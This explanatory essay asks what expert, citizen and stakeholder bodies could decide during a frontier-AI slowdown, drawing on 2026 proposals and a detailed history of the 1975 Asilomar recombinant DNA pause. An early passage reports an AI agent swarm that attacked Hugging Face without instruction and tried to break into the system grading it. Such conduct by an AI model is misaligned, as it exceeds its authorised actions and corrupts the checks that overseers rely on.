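# What deliberative bodies could decide during a technology slowdown

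## Calls to slow AI, and what a deliberative body would be asked to do

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies, more than a thousand of their employees and two members of the US Congress called for slower development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), or at least for the means to slow it. Their first reason was safety. Some also said that people outside the companies have not yet decided what they want from machines more capable than themselves, and would need time to do so. Whether they could use that time well depends as much on institutions as on AI. Scientists and governments have delayed technologies several times before while specialists, officials or ordinary citizens worked out what to do about them. Those episodes are the nearest thing to evidence on what a similar group could decide during an AI slowdown.

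Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that proposals to pause or slow AI had always faced one question: "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks nobody had a good answer in 2023. That year's models could not act coherently as agents, carrying out tasks in the world by themselves, and had no significant ability to deceive, cheat or mount cyberattacks. Researchers who used a pause to study those dangers would have had almost nothing to study. Amodei compares it to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

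By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down, and he gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told the agents to attack it, and they also tried to break into the system that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaves no better could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Researchers also have today's models to work on, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

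Besides making this case for laboratory work, he writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that more time for "the necessary public deliberations" is surely a good thing. That is plausible, but it needs more detail than the rest of his argument. Alignment researchers know roughly what they would do with another year, whereas the public would still need someone to put a question to it, someone to inform it, and an authority with a reason to act on its answer.

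### Who would decide, and when

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, made the first widely noticed call for a pause in March 2023. Its open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. During that time, laboratories and independent experts should write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. If the companies would not stop quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium, or temporary halt. No leading company adopted the pause.

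*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) made a more modest request: that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It argued that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing alone. Employees signed it in July 2026, and by September it had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. It left for later who would impose a slowdown, on what evidence and for how long. Some signatories gave their views on this in personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to begin designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of the AI company Safe Superintelligence,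 thought that only an international scheme would work and that a badly made one could do harm.

Amodei's September plan is more structured. Each company would give outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, so that the evaluators could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to doing this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. This is a slowdown in the strict sense, a deliberate reduction in the speed of development that does not stop it. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

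The November essay shifts much of the responsibility to legislators. Amodei outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve the next one. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic has imposed 14 days on itself and delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei also wants federal rules to be mostly a minimum that states may exceed, and he would leave companies liable for harm even when they comply. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, endorses both positions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He is much less happy with the strategy around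 them, because a company that tries to improve its rivals' safety practices by leading the field also gives them a reason to race.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the companies should be setting the pace at all. He accepts that Amodei is sincere. But Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf expects it to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He is most persuasive on the evaluators. Amodei cites the supervisors who sit inside banks as a precedent, and Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and backs the requirement with heavy fines. He adds that an evaluator who has a desk at Anthropic and the same skills as its staff, but a fifth of their pay, will eventually apply for a job there. Part of this objection is now weaker, because Amodei,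 who had already asked governments to require the same access at other companies, put that requirement into his outline for a law in November. Karpf's doubt about who should write the rules remains, since the outline comes from one of the companies that the law would govern.

On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to human beings. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each threshold. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. The test for the first threshold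 would be whether people can still monitor what a model does.

According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman also write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. That is almost a question that a deliberative body could take up, but Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) adds that they give no timetable and no role to government. Perplexity, the measure that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed, would also be difficult for non-specialists to use, because a member of the public asked to choose a maximum score would first have to learn what a model with that score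 can do. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some gains in ability. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes giving such decisions to a citizens' assembly independent of both laboratories and national governments.

### The Sanders-Casar bill and the White House accord

Two documents from the last week of September 2026 go beyond proposals by individuals, and they take nearly opposite approaches.

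Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September. Its one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban and a temporary pause. The ban covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The pause covers other advanced AI and would last until a new federal agency was running and had established rules and procedures for reviewing models. An advisory board of experts would give the agency scientific and technical advice. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and obtain approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

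The pause therefore ends with an event rather than on a fixed date. This avoids a problem with a six-month pause, which can expire before anyone has written a rule, letting companies resume under the conditions that caused alarm in the first place. But anyone who can hold up the agency, whether by refusing to fund it or by leaving its top post empty, can also prolong the pause. Under the bill, Congress itself would ban building superintelligence, so the agency and its advisers would consider only how other advanced systems may go ahead.

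The bill has not become law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on far milder AI rules. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. They would then need either President Donald Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he describes its development as a race that America must win.

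Six days after the bill appeared, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named for Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the terms. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor them for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that the monitoring works, and a committee of independent board members should oversee the whole arrangement. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but for now the accord creates no new regulatory requirement, and it does not include a pause.

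Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's advantage is speed, since six competitors accepted its terms by signing it, whereas the bill may never pass. But the accord relies on the companies to keep their own promises and gives nobody outside them any new power to object. Casar had already said when he presented the bill that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

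### Three kinds of deliberative body

A deliberative body is a group convened to study a question, hear evidence, discuss it and give a reasoned answer. The advisory board in the Sanders-Casar bill resembles the most familiar kind, the expert commission, in which appointed specialists or public figures advise a government on a set question. Governments use expert commissions for their knowledge, and can have one working within days because they only have to choose the members and persuade them to serve. The selection is also a weakness, because a minister who knows the field can often predict the report from the list of names. Expertise also cannot settle every question. A virologist can estimate how likely a laboratory accident is, but has no special standing on how much risk the neighbours should accept.

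A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who hear from experts before making recommendations. Organisers typically send out thousands of invitations, then draw members from those who accept so that the group resembles the country in age, sex, region and education. An assembly is meant to give its recommendations legitimacy. Someone who dislikes them can at least see that people much like themselves reached them after a fair hearing, with no company shares or seat in parliament to protect. However, members usually know little about the subject at first, so much of the available time goes on teaching them, and whoever picks the teachers has a lot of influence.

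In a multi-stakeholder forum, companies, governments, researchers and civil society groups negotiate or draft a text together. The aim is to secure buy-in, since a company that helped write a rule has less reason to fight it. Companies also know things about their own systems that outsiders don't, but they have strong reason to weaken the rule during drafting. The regular meetings under the White House accord would come close to this model if independent researchers and civil society groups took part.

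The Altman-Brockman proposal raises questions for each kind of body. How far AI should surpass people depends on what people want. Whether a laboratory can still monitor a particular model is a technical question, to which randomly chosen citizens can add little. Whether rival companies will measure and report perplexity in the same way depends largely on whether they agree to. A single body asked to handle all three questions would probably handle some of them badly.

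Almost no deliberative body can make a decision that takes effect without anyone else's consent. Legislatures, ministers and regulators keep that power for themselves. Most bodies make recommendations, and the authority that convened them may adopt the advice, adopt only the parts that suit it, or ignore it. A middle option is for the authority to promise in advance to follow the body's recommendation. Such a promise is usually political rather than legal, and its strength depends on how publicly a leader made it, how many conditions are attached, and the consequences of breaking it. During a slowdown, a company that holds back a model until a body has reported will want to know whether the report will end the wait or start another round of argument.

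A promise of this kind also needs a question whose answer an authority can carry out. The question, the deadline and the promise together make up a body's mandate. "May a company train a model beyond this threshold before outside evaluators have confirmed that they can monitor it?" is a much better question than "How should society govern AI?" A body can answer it with yes, no or yes with conditions, and everyone can then see whether the government kept its promise. With the broader question, almost any later policy could pass as a response to the answer.

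### Four tests for past cases

Advocates of an AI pause usually cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on how to resume gene-splicing experiments they had suspended. Other cases include nuclear power, virus research and climate policy. These cases differ so much that calling each one a success or failure explains little, but four tests make it possible to compare them.

One question is whether the decision was binding, and by what route. A decision binds when others must follow it by law, as a condition of funding, or under a commitment that somebody made in advance. A law covers everyone in its territory, a funding condition covers only those who take the money, and a commitment covers only those who made it. A rule can therefore bind most of a field without covering the laboratory that matters most. A funding condition, for example, may cover nearly everyone in a field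 that depends on public grants but almost no one in frontier AI. Basu notes that in September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

Another test is whether the decision was technically informed. The presence of experts is weak evidence, since a body can listen to them and then write what it would have written anyway. The evidence is stronger if members could question specialists who disagreed with one another, and stronger still if what they learned affected the decision, for instance by leading them to set stricter rules for more dangerous experiments.

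The AI proposals indicate how quickly a body would have to decide. Anthropic's delay is six weeks. The waiting period that Amodei wants in law is two to three months, the 2023 letter asked for six months, and Amodei hopes for a year or two at most. A body that needs three years would miss all of these windows, so "months" can reasonably mean less than a year. Decision time runs from when the body convenes to when it gives its answer. The time until the answer takes effect must be counted separately, because a group can report in ten weeks and then wait two years for a legislature to act.

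The hardest thing to establish is whether the time spent on a decision improved it. Signs that it did include the decision surviving changes of government and new facts, later evidence supporting the judgement of risk behind it, and the body having dealt with the danger that caused the pause. The last is less common than it sounds, because a group under time pressure tends to drift towards the part of a problem it knows how to solve. Each of these signs can mislead, since bad rules can survive through inertia and a careless guess can turn out right.

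In every case, nobody can observe what the same government would have decided in the same year without the pause, and it might have decided the same thing sooner. Other comparisons can sometimes partly fill this gap. If officials had a draft or a declared position before the body met, one can see how far the final decision moved from it. One can also compare the decision with that of a neighbouring country that faced the same question and did not wait. Where members recorded their opinions at the start and again at the end, the change shows that deliberation had an effect, though not that it improved their judgment.

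## The recombinant DNA pause and the Asilomar conference, 1974–1976

The Asilomar conference, named after the centre on the Californian coast where the biologists met, lasted three and a half days. It came in the middle of a roughly three-year process, which began with a letter raising concerns in July 1973 and ended with federal rules in June 1976. Whether the case counts as quick depends on which part of that process one measures.

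### The experiments that caused alarm

Recombinant DNA is DNA that a researcher has joined from different sources. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes the usual procedure. The researcher takes a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that a bacterium carries apart from its main chromosome, and opens it with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular points. The researcher cuts another organism's DNA in the same way. The cuts can leave "sticky" ends that cling to one another, so a foreign fragment can close the loop, and a second enzyme seals the joins. The researcher then puts the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene as it multiplies.

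Biologists usually did this with *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) because they knew it well, but it also lives in the human gut. Their laboratory strain, K-12, came from a hospital patient in the 1920s, and most of them believed it could no longer survive outside a laboratory. Some worried it might still pass its new genes to hardier bacteria before it died.

The first experiment to cause trouble was proposed in June 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and can make human cells in a dish look cancerous. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and by that autumn had decided to postpone the experiment, which never took place. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene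 Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, argues that historians have underrated Mertz, who had already weighed the dangers of genetic engineering against its benefits.

Two years later the technique had become much easier. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, and an audience member remarked that they could now combine any DNA. Two worried researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to schedule a discussion. The next morning, the remaining attendees took about half an hour to vote for a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. Singer and Söll sent it on 17 July.

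### A pause by letter

The Academy turned to Berg, who convened a one-day meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974, nine months after the letter. Berg remembered the biologist Norton Zinder saying that if they had "any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981, and his history of the affair is detailed though hardly neutral.

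In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in *Science* on 26 July 1974 and later known as the Berg letter, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other viral DNA. The eleven signatories asked researchers to think carefully before putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They conceded that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

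The scientists who called for the moratorium had no power to enforce it. Yet according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everybody observed it. The field was small and depended on a few funders who took the request seriously. Britain's Medical Research Council effectively banned the same experiments. The British public was already nervous because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people. The French research agency imposed a similar pause when it reviewed grants. One company shipped restriction enzymes with a printed notice that customers must not use them for the deferred experiments. The moratorium was also easier to accept because it was narrow and researchers knew roughly when a meeting would reconsider it.

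### Three and a half days at Asilomar

The conference opened on 24 February 1975. According to Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010), 153 people attended: 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Berg had the final say on the invitations. The journalists agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants on the first morning that if they failed to agree, there was nobody else they could turn to.

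Three working groups drafted proposals before the conference. The plasmid group, led by Richard Novick, brought a long report that sorted experiments into six classes, the last of which it considered too dangerous to perform. A second group dealt with DNA from animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. It was especially wary of "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher cuts up an organism's entire DNA and puts the unsorted fragments into bacteria. The virus group had misunderstood the timetable and wrote its two-page report on the Sunday night before the conference. It advised that most work could go ahead under the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for tumour viruses. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, added a dissent arguing that researchers should wait until they had safer carriers for the DNA. A day later the whole group accepted that safer carriers were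 desirable.

The plasmid report annoyed many in the room. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without such categories, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, asked whether anyone believed that even the bacterial work carried "absolutely no hazard". He also promoted breeding bacteria, plasmids and viruses too feeble to survive outside the laboratory, an idea nearly everybody could support. Several specialists in one bacterial virus stayed up that night and by morning had designed a safer version of it on paper.

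The lawyers spoke on the third evening. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained negligence, strict liability and workers' compensation. He pointed out that laboratories are also workplaces, so the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over recombinant DNA. According to Fredrickson, this frightened the scientists more than anything else the lawyers said and made them determined to leave with a finished agreement. That motive is less flattering than concern for public safety, but it probably mattered a good deal.

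The organisers spent the night writing a provisional statement and handed it out the next morning, with a deadline of noon. Brenner forced a first vote on ending the pause and resuming work with safeguards, which passed overwhelmingly. Participants argued over the details until the lunch bell rang. Berg then asked for a show of hands on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen. He, Watson, Joshua Lederberg and one or two others voted against it.

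The lopsided vote overstates how far the participants agreed. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, thought most of the others were "a bunch of innocents abroad". He later explained that he voted for the statement anyway because he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative.

Anderson's complaint also bears on how well informed the decision was. The conference had ample expertise in genetics but too few people who studied infection, which was the subject of much of the fear. When Anderson asked which members of the plasmid group had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, they admitted that they had too little. He and a colleague presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The plasmid group had also made calculations about the danger from K-12, but the debate moved too fast for participants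 to absorb them.

### Matching containment to risk

For months biologists had argued over whether to keep the moratorium or lift it. Peterson quotes Berg as saying that "what turned the debate around" was a suggestion to estimate the risk of each type of experiment and require stricter precautions for the riskier ones.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of risk: minimal, low, moderate and high. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind airlocks, showered on the way out and filtered or burned the exhaust air. Brenner's weakened organisms provided biological containment, which the statement treated as more important than this physical containment. Some experiments had to wait regardless of the precautions taken, including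 work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, with toxin genes, and with more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

NIH later turned this into two numbered scales, P1 to P4 for physical containment and EK1 to EK3 for biological containment. EK1 was the ordinary K-12 strain. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the strain until only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, they also had to confirm its safety with further tests, such as feeding it to animals.

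To find a gene, a researcher might cut up all of a bird's DNA and put the fragments into *E. coli*. The rules that Singer summarises required P3 (a laboratory with lower air pressure than the rest of the building) and EK2 (a weakened strain) for this experiment, because nobody could be sure what else the fragments contained. If the researcher first purified the fragment of interest to 99 per cent and showed that it carried no harmful genes, the requirement fell by one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. The same experiment with unpurified monkey DNA needed P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3, because a virus hidden in a monkey's cells is more likely to infect people. Since NIH had not yet certified any EK3 strain, only the few P4 laboratories could do it. P1 and EK1 were enough for DNA from a harmless bacterium that already swaps genes with *E. coli* in nature.

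This scheme let people who disagreed about the danger sign the same document. They had to agree that one experiment was riskier than another, but not on how likely either was to start an epidemic. It also gave impatient researchers something to work on, since anyone who bred a weaker bacterium could hope for less strict laboratory requirements. However, a numbered scale looks more exact than the guesses behind it. Fredrickson writes that one working group applied its containment conditions "arbitrarily". A strict enough requirement also amounted to a ban for anyone without access to a high-containment laboratory.

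### Seven months to a consensus, 23 to a rule

| Date | Event | Time since the Berg letter |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 1973 | Gordon conference letter | 12 months before |
| 26 July 1974 | Berg letter | – |
| 27 February 1975 | Asilomar participants approve the provisional statement | 7 months |
| 28 February 1975 | NIH committee adopts it as interim rules | 7 months |
| 23 June 1976 | NIH issues its guidelines | 23 months |
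| 22 December 1978 | NIH issues the first major revision | 53 months |

The organisers first met to plan the conference on 10 September 1974, so the decision time was about five and a half months. The day after the conference closed, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The statement therefore had some binding force within seven months of the start of the pause.

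The interim rules were a few pages of broad categories that left each investigator to judge whether an experiment needed more protection. NIH needed another sixteen months to write rules that laboratories could follow and funders could check. When the NIH committee produced a full draft in the summer of 1975, many biologists thought it weaker than what they had agreed at Asilomar. Berg objected, 48 participants at another workshop signed a protest, and *Science* reported that an NIH group had caused an uproar by "drafting laxer rules". The committee tightened the draft in December. In February 1976 Fredrickson put it before a second panel, which included ethicists, students, a judge and a consumer advocate, and invited environmental groups to comment. Meanwhile, a colleague warned him that scientists waiting for the guidelines were "close to mutiny".

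The final guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar statement, as NIH (1976) pointed out in its announcement, so the extra sixteen months did affect the decision. For example, the virus group at Asilomar had begun by recommending that work with animal virus DNA follow the existing rules for moderate-risk tumour viruses. By June 1976, a researcher who wanted to put such DNA into *E. coli* needed P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. The Cancer Institute, by contrast, let researchers handle the whole SV40 virus under conditions equivalent to P2. The rules for the DNA were stricter because a gut bacterium might carry the viral genes to places the virus could not reach alone, but the margin was still very large for a danger nobody had observed.

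### Whom the rules bound

NIH had no legal power to regulate anyone, but it made compliance with its guidelines a condition of funding and sent them to about 25,000 grantees and contractors. Other federal agencies that funded research adopted them too. In the mid-1970s the guidelines covered most of the field, because the government funded most of the work. NIH also enforced them. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorisation to treat two patients with recombinant DNA. Fredrickson penalised his existing grants and limited his ability to win new ones for three years. Federal officials used their control of research money again in 2014, when they paused funding for some risky virus research.

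Companies that paid for their own recombinant DNA research could ignore the NIH guidelines without breaking any federal rule on that research. In *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, Johnson (1982) reported that most had complied voluntarily. They had some reason to, because Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, told the Food and Drug Administration to announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their makers had followed the guidelines. Firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly also submitted plans to the NIH committee for review.

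Congress tried to close this gap and failed. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, members introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979. Some would have licensed researchers and laboratories, and at least one would have stopped the research pending a risk assessment. Two bills, S. 1217 and H.R. 11192, got through committee, but neither reached the floor. In 1980 a senator proposed only that private laboratories notify the government of their work, and Congress did not act on that either. Members disagreed, and scientists lobbied to keep the matter with NIH. Some cities and states passed rules of their own, beginning with Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the council relied on a board of residents.

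Britain shows that the gap was avoidable. A British working party finished its guidelines in the summer of 1976, at about the same time as NIH, and the country's Health and Safety Commission had legal authority to enforce them in industrial, government and university laboratories. The Americans saved little time by settling for a funding condition, but they gained flexibility, because NIH could change guidelines more easily than Congress could amend a law. They also spared scientists a regulator they did not want.

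### Too cautious, or able to learn?

The feared epidemics never came. Scientists held a series of workshops in 1977 and 1978, including one at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that there was no serious risk of K-12 becoming a dangerous gut pathogen. NIH eased its requirements in December 1978 and twice more in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted most work with K-12, which researchers used in about 80 per cent of all recombinant DNA studies. By then, Baltimore and another biologist, Allan Campbell, had proposed turning the remaining requirements into a voluntary code. The advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for a version of the requirements that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

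The original estimates of risk were too high, at least for K-12, though that does not necessarily mean the whole exercise was a mistake. The better evidence comes from the years after 1981, when most laboratories went back to ordinary practice for most experiments and no new epidemic followed. The absence of accidents before then is weak evidence either way, because the precautions were in force and may have worked.

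A body that has to act before the evidence exists will often get the estimate wrong, so being able to correct itself matters more than being right at first. Berg and colleagues had written in 1975 that standards should start high and change as knowledge improved. NIH's 1976 rules called for a review at least once a year, but they had no procedure for making changes until the revision of December 1978. LeRoy Walters, a former member of the advisory committee, considers the missing procedure a bigger fault than the initial strictness. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he estimates that Asilomar and the committee together set research back by two or three years at most.

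Two other things slowed the learning. The Berg letter had called for experiments to measure the hazards, but NIH did not publish its proposed plan for a risk-assessment programme until April 1979, after it had begun to relax the rules. Fredrickson acknowledges that the rules also restricted some of the experiments that could have shown whether they were necessary. On balance, the design allowed the rules to be corrected in light of evidence, but the first big correction came almost four years after Asilomar, and part of it rested on evidence of a kind that Anderson had presented at the conference.

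### What the organisers left out

Baltimore opened the conference by limiting discussion to safety, which excluded the questions of whether anyone should develop genetic engineering at all and how to keep it out of weapons. On the third morning somebody distributed an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. The group did not believe molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely "alone" and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The organisers had invited Jonathan Beckwith, a prominent member of the group, but he could not come, and they turned down the junior researcher he suggested in his place.

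The participants knew that safety was not a purely technical matter. In January 1973, at an earlier Asilomar meeting on tumour viruses, Francis Black of Yale had said that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with progress against cancer. Watson answered that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research. Members of the public who might be put at risk did not take part in either conference.

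The organisers and their allies defended the narrow agenda on practical grounds. Scientists could agree on containment, they argued, but a debate on the future of genetic engineering would have consumed the meeting, and Congress or a hostile agency might then have imposed sweeping restrictions that would be hard to undo. People who cared about the larger questions could pursue them elsewhere. Even Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy who faulted the choice of participants and the handling of dissent, conceded that a more open process risked losing control of the issues. This defence is fairly convincing for the few days of the meeting in February, but weaker for the years that followed, when the same scientists lobbied to keep the subject away from Congress, which might have taken up the questions they had set aside.

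On weapons, the defenders could also point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). When the NIH committee considered adding a ban on weapons work to its guidelines in 1982, it decided that the convention already covered the matter.

The conference's handling of commerce is harder to excuse. Yi shows that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium and three months before the conference. The inventors were Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the Berg letter, and Berg knew of the application. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Stanford argued that a patent would help it control how others used the technology. Yi finds little evidence that the patent did so, and notes that researchers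 at Boyer's university broke the safety rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. None of this proves that money shaped the Asilomar statement, and Cohen, who had a direct interest, voted against the statement. But the meeting produced rules enforced through public grants just as the most valuable work was beginning to move to private companies.

Members of the public eventually joined the NIH committee. Califano had it enlarged in December 1978, and six of its fourteen new members were not biologists. A former congressman, Ray Thornton, later became its chairman. Fredrickson had feared that lay members would not understand the science, but he came to think they had calmed the politics. If he was right, the organisers of the 1975 conference overestimated the risk of including outsiders.

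Historians marked the fiftieth anniversary in 2025 by broadening the history of Asilomar. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* traces Europe's part, from a 1971 summer school in Sicily, where Berg and about eighty others argued over the hazards until midnight, to a European advisory committee that worked on guidelines from 1975 to 1980. Berg seems never to have reached a simple verdict on the early caution. He suggested later in life that it may have contributed much to the technology's success, but Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) opens with him unwilling to say whether he regretted raising the alarm.

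In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) disputes the idea that regulation held the field back. Fear of recombinant DNA led to local rules in Greater Boston, which later developed the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and Scheffler argues that those rules made it possible for the industry to operate. One region's experience can't show that strict rules attract companies, since Boston also had its universities. But it is evidence against the prediction, common among scientists in the 1970s, that local politicians would stifle the research if they were allowed to regulate it.

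## The citizens who set the rules for gene research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–1977

On 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on whether to allow recombinant DNA research in the city. Harvard University was planning a P3 laboratory there, the second-strictest kind. Unlike the organisers of Asilomar, who had kept the public out of the discussion, the council asked a nurse, an engineer, a nun, a businessman and five other residents to study the danger. It turned their advice into law about a month after receiving it.

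### How the dispute reached city hall

Harvard had advertised a public meeting about its plans that February in the classified pages of a local newspaper. According to Scheffler, the notice described plans to renovate space for research on animal cells, tumours, viruses and plasmids, but did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. Several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch a university committee review it. In June a weekly newspaper ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", which a secretary brought to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

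Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, but his complaint about the gene research was reasonable. The university wanted to do it in a densely populated city and had barely told the residents.

The councillors found the science difficult. In *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), a film of the hearing by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations. According to Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), he asked whether everyone in the room had *E. coli* inside them, and whether the scientists could guarantee that there was no risk. Mark Ptashne, the Harvard biologist who spoke in favor of the research, replied that no such experiment had produced a known dangerous organism and that people ran greater risks crossing the street. Jonathan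 King, an MIT biologist, told the council that people in his laboratories got sick.

Another councillor, David Clem, decided that he could not evaluate the technical risk, so he looked instead at how scientists had written the guidelines. He told Maxine Singer, who had come to explain them for NIH, that people with a vested interest in an activity should not also regulate it. A layperson can make that judgement without knowing biology. It was a good reason for the council to seek a second opinion, but the council could not use it to determine whether the guidelines were strict enough.

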